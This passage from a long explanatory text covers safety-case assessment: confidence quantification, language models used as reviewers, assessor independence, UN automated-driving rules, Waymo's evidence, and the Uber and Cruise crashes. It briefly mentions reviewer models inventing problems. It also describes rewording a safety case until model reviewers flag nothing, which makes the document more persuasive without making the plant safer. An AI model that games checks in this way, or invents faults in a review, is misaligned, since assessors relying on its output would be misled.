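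All three calculations also assume that the reports are independent. If the second auditor had unknowingly checked the same eight records, the calculated confidence would have risen just as much, even though the assessor would have learned almost nothing.

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results in ordinary use. The inventors seldom run controlled experiments or compare their results with history, and usually present one example in which the answer looks reasonable. Graydon and Holloway showed that the techniques can also give implausible answers.

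Multiplying confidence across sub-claims can penalise an author for making an argument clearer. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident in a claim, and the author then splits it into ten sub-claims to make the argument easier to follow. If the assessor gives each sub-claim 90% and multiplies them as if they were independent, confidence in the original claim falls to 35%, even though the plant hasn't changed and the argument is arguably better. This gives an author who wants a good score a reason to write a vaguer argument with fewer steps.

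The paper by Herd and colleagues addresses some of these problems by giving every kind of link in a safety argument a defined operation in subjective logic. One operation combines independent evidence for a claim and reduces uncertainty. Another averages opinions based on overlapping evidence, so two auditors who had checked the same records would leave the confidence at 90%. The assessor must either keep assumptions visible as conditions on the claims above them or include the doubt about them once and mark them as used, so that nobody subtracts the same doubt twice.

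The assessor also scores each inference. For a step from evidence to a claim, this means judging how likely the claim is if the evidence is sound and how likely it is if the evidence isn't. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the reactor's simulator results are accurate. If they are, the chance that the controller meets its limit of 0.1 demands per year is 70%, because the simulator may not match the plant. If they aren't, the chance is 40%. The claim's probability is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 67%. More testing in the same simulator could raise this to 70% at most, so the team should spend its money on checking the simulator against the plant.

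That result is useful and depends only on the rough size of the inputs. The exact figure deserves much less trust, because somebody had to supply the 70% and the 40%, and the paper illustrates the method with a simple assessment instead of testing it against real outcomes. Graydon and Holloway complained about this kind of support. Cleaner rules for combining opinions cannot make the opinions accurate. The reactor's assessor could reasonably use such numbers to decide which doubt to investigate next, but should not accept or reject the controller based on whether a total is above or below 95%.

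### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing takes a lot of expert time, and two experts may find different faults, so people have been trying to automate part of it. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues started with checks of the reasoning in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2016), because manual reviews needed expensive expertise. Reviewers can now give a large language model the whole argument and ask for a review.

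Yu and colleagues tried this with four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They collected the criteria that human reviewers use and wrote each as a formal rule, along with the problems that breaking it would cause and possible fixes. They put these rules in each model's instructions and had it review safety cases and other assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, written in GSN. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness.

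DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. Most of the models gave fairly good reviews, but they sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to help an author. Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. All four models are now far behind the best available, so the ranking is mainly historical and the complaints about quality may no longer apply.

The scoring is a bigger limitation, because a review can be coherent, useful and informative and still miss the one fault that matters. A better test would be to plant known faults in a set of safety cases, then count how many each reviewer finds and how many false alarms they raise. In 2006, Greenwell and colleagues planned a trial like this with students and professional engineers, to find out whether their list of fallacies helped people. Giving the same cases to language models and people would allow a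 direct comparison.

Reading the Nimrod safety case would not have been enough to find all its errors. The analysts wrote that a fire suppression system protected the area, but there was no such system, and nothing in the sentence showed that. A model could have detected that hazard H73 was still open, which would have been enough to stop the approval. To find out that the fire suppression system was missing, somebody had to look inside the aircraft or give the model its drawings and maintenance records.

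The reactor's assessor could sensibly use several models to look for flaws in the argument before reviewing it, as long as the assessor doesn't take a failure to find any as evidence that the argument is sound. The supplier can run the same models first and revise the wording until they find no more flaws. This improves the safety case if the supplier has fixed the problems, but if it has only found phrasing that the models don't flag, the document becomes more persuasive without any change to the plant.

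### Independence, payment and access to evidence

QinetiQ was separate from both BAE and the project team, so the Nimrod formally had an independent adviser. The review found that QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent a poorly briefed person to the critical handover meeting and asked no intelligent questions there. A reviewer from a separate organisation is free to object, but may still lack the time, knowledge or inclination to do so.

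Similar complaints predate the Nimrod case. Haddon-Cave quotes a former railway inspector who told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. They checked whether a company was following its safety case, but seldom whether the safety case was any good. An assessor's contract should therefore require a judgement on the claims themselves.

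The operator usually has to pay for the assessment, and the assessor would like to be hired again, which is a reason to be lenient. Payment can also influence the people who write safety cases. Haddon-Cave thought that some consultants produced long documents partly to justify their invoices. At the reactor, the regulator could choose the assessor from an approved list, and the operator could pay a fixed fee in advance, whatever the verdict. The assessor might still want to be liked, but the operator could no longer choose a lenient one.

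A safety case can also suffer when its writers are too far removed from the system. Inge and colleagues describe consultants who write safety cases with little access to information about the design or how people use it, so their reports reflect neither the designer's good work nor the real hazards. Haddon-Cave recommended bringing the writing in-house. The people who run the reactor should help write its safety case, and outsiders should judge it.

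Outside reviewers need an expert on reactors and an expert on learned controllers, and the expert on learned controllers may well have worked for the supplier. Leveson's doubt about regulators' expertise is hard to answer here. A small regulator could hire specialists for a single case, but it would still need to know enough to recognise a bad answer.

Finally, the assessor can judge only the evidence they can see, and the supplier may regard the training data, the reward and the failed versions of the controller as trade secrets. A confidentiality agreement, or a visit to the supplier's office to inspect the records, would usually solve this. If the supplier still refuses, the assessor should mark every claim that depends on the hidden material as unsupported. The operator will then have to find other evidence for those claims or keep the old controller.

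## How safety cases are used to approve driverless cars

A driverless car has no fallback as simple as the shutdown that the reactor's operator can put around the learned controller and base most of the safety argument on. The car's learned software interprets data from cameras and other sensors, predicts what other road users will do and, in some designs, chooses the path. The people at risk include pedestrians and cyclists who never chose to take part, and nobody can list everything they might do.

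A complete set of driving tests for a driverless car would be almost impossible to write, so regulators have started asking manufacturers for a safety case. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, approved UN Regulation No. 185 and the parallel Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). Both cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving while switched on, though some can prompt a person in the car to take over.

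### What the UN rules ask a manufacturer to show

The top claim is that the system is free from unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a "competent and careful" human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). To support this claim, the safety case must show that the manufacturer has defined safety objectives, found and reduced the hazards, and tested the system enough for its intended use, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft regulation. The manufacturer must also describe the operating domain, including the types of road, speed limits, weather and lighting.

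Sidley notes that the rules' driving requirements are qualitative. For example, the system's driving must not cause a collision, and if a collision is unavoidable, the system must aim to make it less severe. The rules set no numerical limit like the reactor's 5 runaways in a million per year. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can handle qualitative requirements, using an earlier UN regulation on automated lane keeping. For a specific requirement, such as a minimum following distance, the manufacturer can submit a table of all the tests. A general requirement has no agreed measure, so the manufacturer has to show how the system responds in relevant situations and argue that the response is good enough.

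The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. A simulator can repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times, but only as accurately as its model allows. Track tests involve real tyres and rain but few unexpected events. Those are common on public roads, but testers can't repeat them. The authority can ask for more tests if it doubts the evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), on a website that catalogues vehicle rulemaking, summarises a proposed amendment from June 2026 that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

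The manufacturer must also run a safety management system for the whole life of the vehicle, with regular internal and external audits. Once the cars are on the road, it must monitor them, investigate and report safety-relevant events, and use what it learns to revise its hazard analysis. Each car carries a recorder for this purpose. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on the management system, safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

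This leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever reads the safety case. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, objected to that in comments described in Collision Repair Mag's *U.S. ADS Oversight*. It wanted measurable criteria for the comparison with a careful driver. It also wanted independent verification or an evaluation led by the regulator, so that a safety case would not depend only on the manufacturer's claims. The audits partly address this, but auditing a company's procedures can't establish how well its cars drive.

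In a September 2026 paper, the British delegation pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. Where a requirement has no assessment provision, the manufacturer has to make a claim without knowing what evidence the authority will accept. GlobalAutoRegs' *GRVA Workshop on ADS Implementation Kick-off Meeting* (2026) summarises the paper along with many other proposals for a second phase of the rules.

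### What legal force the rules have

Two other documents are useful for comparison: the standard UL 4600 and Britain's draft safety principles for automated vehicles.

| Document | Who uses it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | Authorities that approve a type of vehicle before sale | Not yet in force in early December 2026; governments can object until about 30 January 2027 |
| GTR 26 | Governments, as a basis for their own rules | Established in June 2026, but binds manufacturers only where a government puts it into national law |
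| UL 4600 | Manufacturers and independent assessors | Voluntary |
| British safety principles | The government, when it authorises and monitors automated vehicles | Still a draft in September 2026 |

After the June vote, Regulation 185 still needed a further step before it could enter into force. GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records that one committee adopted the regulation's text under a 1958 international agreement, and another established GTR 26 under a 1998 agreement. In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the 1958 agreement six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, it counts as adopted and enters into force on the same day. It won't apply to a country that has objected, or to one that has given notice that it does not intend to start applying it then.

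The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027 as the effective date, which fits the notice. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gives an expected date about a month after the vote, but Regulation 185 cannot take effect that soon.

GTR 26 needs no further international vote, but each government has to decide what to do with it. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road-safety regulator, says that a country is expected to start incorporating all or part of the text and must explain in writing if it can't. Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. American law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA is instead updating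 its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. China told the UN working party that the Chinese regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

A guidance document is supposed to explain how to structure the safety case and what evidence to provide. GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* lists it among the papers for the forum's session of 16 to 20 November 2026, for discussion only. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the forum may adopt it in March 2027, so Regulation 185 could be in force for more than a month before governments agree how to interpret it. This matters because countries that apply the regulation recognise each other's approvals, as AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026)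 explains. A manufacturer could take a weak safety case to the most lenient authority and then sell the car in the other countries.

UL 4600 (2020) gives much more detail about the safety case itself. It lists topics and common mistakes that the case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no maximum crash rate. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) grouped it with functional safety as a "process measure". A manufacturer could reasonably use UL 4600 to write the case and the UN rules to decide what it must show.

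Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard close to the UN's. Its safety principles must aim for cars that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) summarises the draft principles, which include obeying traffic rules, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and protecting vulnerable road users. ITS UK, an industry body for transport technology, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Consumer Reports made nearly the same request about the UN rules, so both companies and their critics want careful driving defined before anyone has to judge a car against that standard.

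### Waymo's method

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has published more about its safety case than most of its competitors. Favarò and colleagues at Waymo set out the method in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023). The top claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. To support it, the company sorts hazards into three groups: those from the design of the hardware and software, from how the car drives, and from running the service, such as a passenger leaving a door open. It sets acceptance criteria for each group and tests against them before releasing new software. After release, it compares what happens on the road with its predictions.

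A separate review checks whether the argument covers everything it should and whether the evidence supports it. This is similar to the separate confidence argument that Bishop and colleagues recommend. The structure is sensible, but the paper describes Waymo's method without giving the thresholds or test results for a particular release. An outsider can therefore assess the method but not whether a given release is safe enough.

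Applying the "competent and careful" standard also requires a driver to compare with, so Waymo built a computer model of one that is never drunk or distracted and always watches the danger. Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 16 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated each one with either their software or the model driver replacing a driver who had to react to someone else's mistake. The software avoided 12 of the crashes (75%) and the model driver avoided 10 (62.5%). The comparison suits the legal standard, but 16 crashes are far too few to show that the software is better.

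### What the mileage can show

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The American death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the 3/t rule for failure-free testing, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

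That distance looked out of reach in 2016. Waymo reported 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025, up from 96 million three months earlier. At that pace it would reach 275 million around December 2026, but its fleet was growing, so it has probably passed that figure already.

Driving the required distance is not enough, because the calculation assumes no deaths. By late 2025, Waymo cars had been in at least two fatal crashes. In San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car. In Tempe that September, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, and another vehicle then hit the rider. Neither crash seems to have been the software's fault, but the human death rate also includes deaths caused by someone else's mistake. With two deaths, the distance needed rises to about 578 million miles. Waymo has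 also changed its software many times while accumulating its miles, so strictly speaking many different systems drove them.

The required mileage also depends on which human driver the cars are compared with. About 30% of American road deaths involve drunk drivers. If a competent and careful driver is assumed to be at least sober, the rate to beat falls to about 0.76 deaths per 100 million miles, and driverless cars would have to travel about 390 million miles without a death to show that they are safer.

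Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the evidence about them is better. Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas. They adjusted the human figures for where Waymo drives and for unreported injuries. Waymo's cars had about 80% fewer crashes with any injury and 85% fewer with a serious injury, though the 95% confidence interval for serious injuries runs from 39% to 99%. Waymo's figures for the 127 million miles are similar.

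Critics can fairly object that Waymo supplied the data and employs most of the researchers, and that the benchmark needs several adjustments. The largest is probably the one for unreported injuries, which assumes that about a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be about 71%. A study with the insurer Swiss Re used insurance claims instead of police reports and found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles. Waymo employees worked on that study too, but its result agrees with the one based on police reports. Only a large error would reverse the result for the cities and conditions in which the cars drove.

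Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the writing of UL 4600, objects that a low average risk can hide a shift of risk from one group of people to another, and that it doesn't excuse driving that would count as negligent in a human. If a company's cars halved total deaths but ran over more children, they would be unacceptable despite the better average. The safety case therefore has to include claims about particular groups and traffic laws, which totals can't support.

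### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency, it waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

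Each of these decisions depended on the claim that the person in the driver's seat would step in, but that person was looking at a phone. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two to one, and the NTSB criticised its poor supervision of operators and its lack of measures against complacency. An assessor checking the evidence that operators would step in would have asked how often they looked away. Uber published a safety case framework in 2019, after the accident.

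People still have a similar role in some systems that the UN rules cover. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group proposed stricter conditions for handing control to a person. The person would have to be in a physical position to drive and have responded appropriately to the handover. If the person didn't meet both conditions in time, the car would have to bring itself to a safe state.

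### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, with technical help from the consultancy Exponent. They found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision and lost track of the pedestrian. The car was supposed to move out of traffic after a side collision, but staying where it was would have been much safer. The safety argument assumed that pulling over after a crash reduces risk, which is true only if the car can tell that nobody is underneath it.

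The UN rules call the stable state that a car should reach when it can't continue a "mitigated risk condition". A British paper from September 2026 lists open questions about how to define this condition, how to assess its risk and what the car has to do afterwards. Until governments answer them, a manufacturer should treat the manoeuvre that brings the car to this state as a source of hazards and examine it as carefully as ordinary driving.

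The accident also showed that a company may not report its failures fully. Cruise did not at first make clear to regulators that the car had dragged the pedestrian. California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 cars the next month. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. In-service reporting under the UN rules also depends on the manufacturer, which holds the recordings and has the most to lose if they show a failure. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring the original data as well as the company's summary.

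### Recalls and investigations in 2025 and 2026

More recent incidents have mostly been less serious, but they show which safety-case claims fail once a service grows. Recalls after these incidents are usually software updates.

| Date | Event | Claim or assumption in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Waymo recalled 1,212 cars after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | The software avoids obstacles that a competent driver would see |
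| May 2025 | Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled 270 cars after a collision in Las Vegas | The software correctly predicts what an approaching car will do |
| December 2025 | Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars that might drive past stopped school buses | The cars obey traffic law throughout their operating domain |
| December 2025 | Waymo cars blocked streets in San Francisco during a power cut | Remote staff can help every car that asks |
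| January 2026 | A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation | A car that reacts quickly is a careful driver |

The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 times that Waymo cars illegally passed its buses, including several after the company had updated the software to prevent this. Nobody was hurt, so these violations do not make the comparison of injury rates any less favorable.

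The power cut is an example of common-cause failure. Waymo's software can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm what the car has detected. This works when a few lights fail, but when a large part of the city lost power, many cars sent requests at the same time and waited in the road for answers. In October 2026, Britain suggested that the UN consider requirements for how a car should behave when expected remote support doesn't arrive.

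After the Santa Monica collision, Waymo said its car had braked from 17 miles per hour to less than 6, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. This may be true, but it compares only how two drivers react from the same starting speed. A careful driver passing double-parked cars outside a school might already have slowed down. Stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, so if the braking was constant, a car travelling at about 16 miles per hour would have stopped in the distance Waymo's car took to slow down. NHTSA therefore set out to examine whether the car was cautious enough for its surroundings. A safety case that assesses care only after a hazard appears would miss this part of the standard.

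### Whether approval moves the testing onto public roads

Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that European approval does not resolve the risks of automated driving before the cars go on sale. The article covers the EU's Regulation 2022/1426, an earlier set of approval rules, but the UN rules have the same main features. The regulation limits where the cars may drive, tests how the whole system behaves instead of testing its parts, and relies on road trials and monitoring after sale. Eriksson thinks this removes the boundary between testing and use, so that regulators keep adjusting the rules and manufacturers keep adjusting the technology while members of the public have become subjects in an experiment.

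Regulators justify this approach by arguing that laboratory tests can't reproduce everything people do in traffic. A manufacturer can start with a few cars in a small area and expand as the evidence grows, as with the A320 fleet described earlier. Waiting also has a downside, because crashes involving human drivers kill around 40,000 people a year in the United States alone. In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), Francois Guichard, secretary of the UN working party on automated vehicles, says that common rules would allow companies to expand safely across markets. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, is more cautious. In its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director calls the rules a beginning and says that operational experience will be the true test.

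Eriksson is right that approval leaves much of the uncertainty in place, and the FIA effectively concedes this in its statement. Staged deployment can still be reasonable, since aircraft and medicines also enter use before anybody knows their rarest effects. But passengers and patients usually have some choice, whereas pedestrians can't opt out of encountering a robotaxi, so someone should decide in advance what results would stop the expansion. Cruise's deployment in San Francisco was staged, yet California regulators allowed it to expand its paid service to all hours in August 2023 despite objections from city officials, who had complained that its cars obstructed emergency vehicles. The accident happened less than two months later.

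Monitoring also has to provide usable figures. Consumer Reports asked for the number of miles driven with the system on, because a count of crashes means little without it. The European Commission has used data on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test whether warning signs, such as a short gap to the car in front, could serve as safety performance indicators. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the best indicator would rate the crash as riskier about 88% of the time. This is promising for comparing fleets or software versions. It is much less useful for predicting a particular crash, because normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alarms would be false.

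### Models that drive end to end or follow instructions

Many developers are replacing separate programs for detecting, predicting and planning with a single AI model that does the whole driving task. Japan told the UN drafting group in October 2026 that such end-to-end systems can respond flexibly and need less detailed maps. But it is harder to see why an end-to-end system made a decision, reproduce a failure or find the cause of an accident. Investigators could trace Uber's failure to the way its software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. With an end-to-end model, they might learn only that the car did not brake. Japan proposed identifying the problems before deciding whether the rules need special requirements for these systems.

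The Netherlands has suggested a management system for AI that would cover training data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. It would avoid the need to design tests for particular AI products or reapprove each model update. That would suit companies that release updates often, but as with monthly retraining at the reactor, there could be very little evidence about any one version.

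Vision-language-action models also accept instructions in ordinary language. A passenger might tell the car to overtake or reverse, so the car has to determine whether following the instruction is safe. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two GSN patterns, one arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and the other that it accepts safe ones. The second is necessary because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first but be useless, or even dangerous if the passenger had told it to stop.

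To fill in the patterns, the team goes through nine driving situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. For each, it works out what could happen if the car obeyed a dangerous instruction, how severe and likely the harm would be, and whether anybody could prevent it. It also records what should happen after a safe instruction. Yu and colleagues applied this to SimLingo, a research model that uses a camera to drive in the CARLA simulator.

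The patterns are a reasonable start and address a hazard that earlier templates such as AMLAS were not written for. Their weakness is that a list of situations doesn't cover the ways people phrase instructions. "Reverse" may be safe in an empty car park but deadly with a child behind the car, and a passenger can also give an instruction that is vague, sarcastic or partly unsafe. The simulator also influences what counts as success, since one reason given for accepting safe instructions is to avoid penalty points. A manufacturer using these patterns for Regulation 185 would have to replace that reason with evidence about real passengers and state which instructions lie outside the operating domain.
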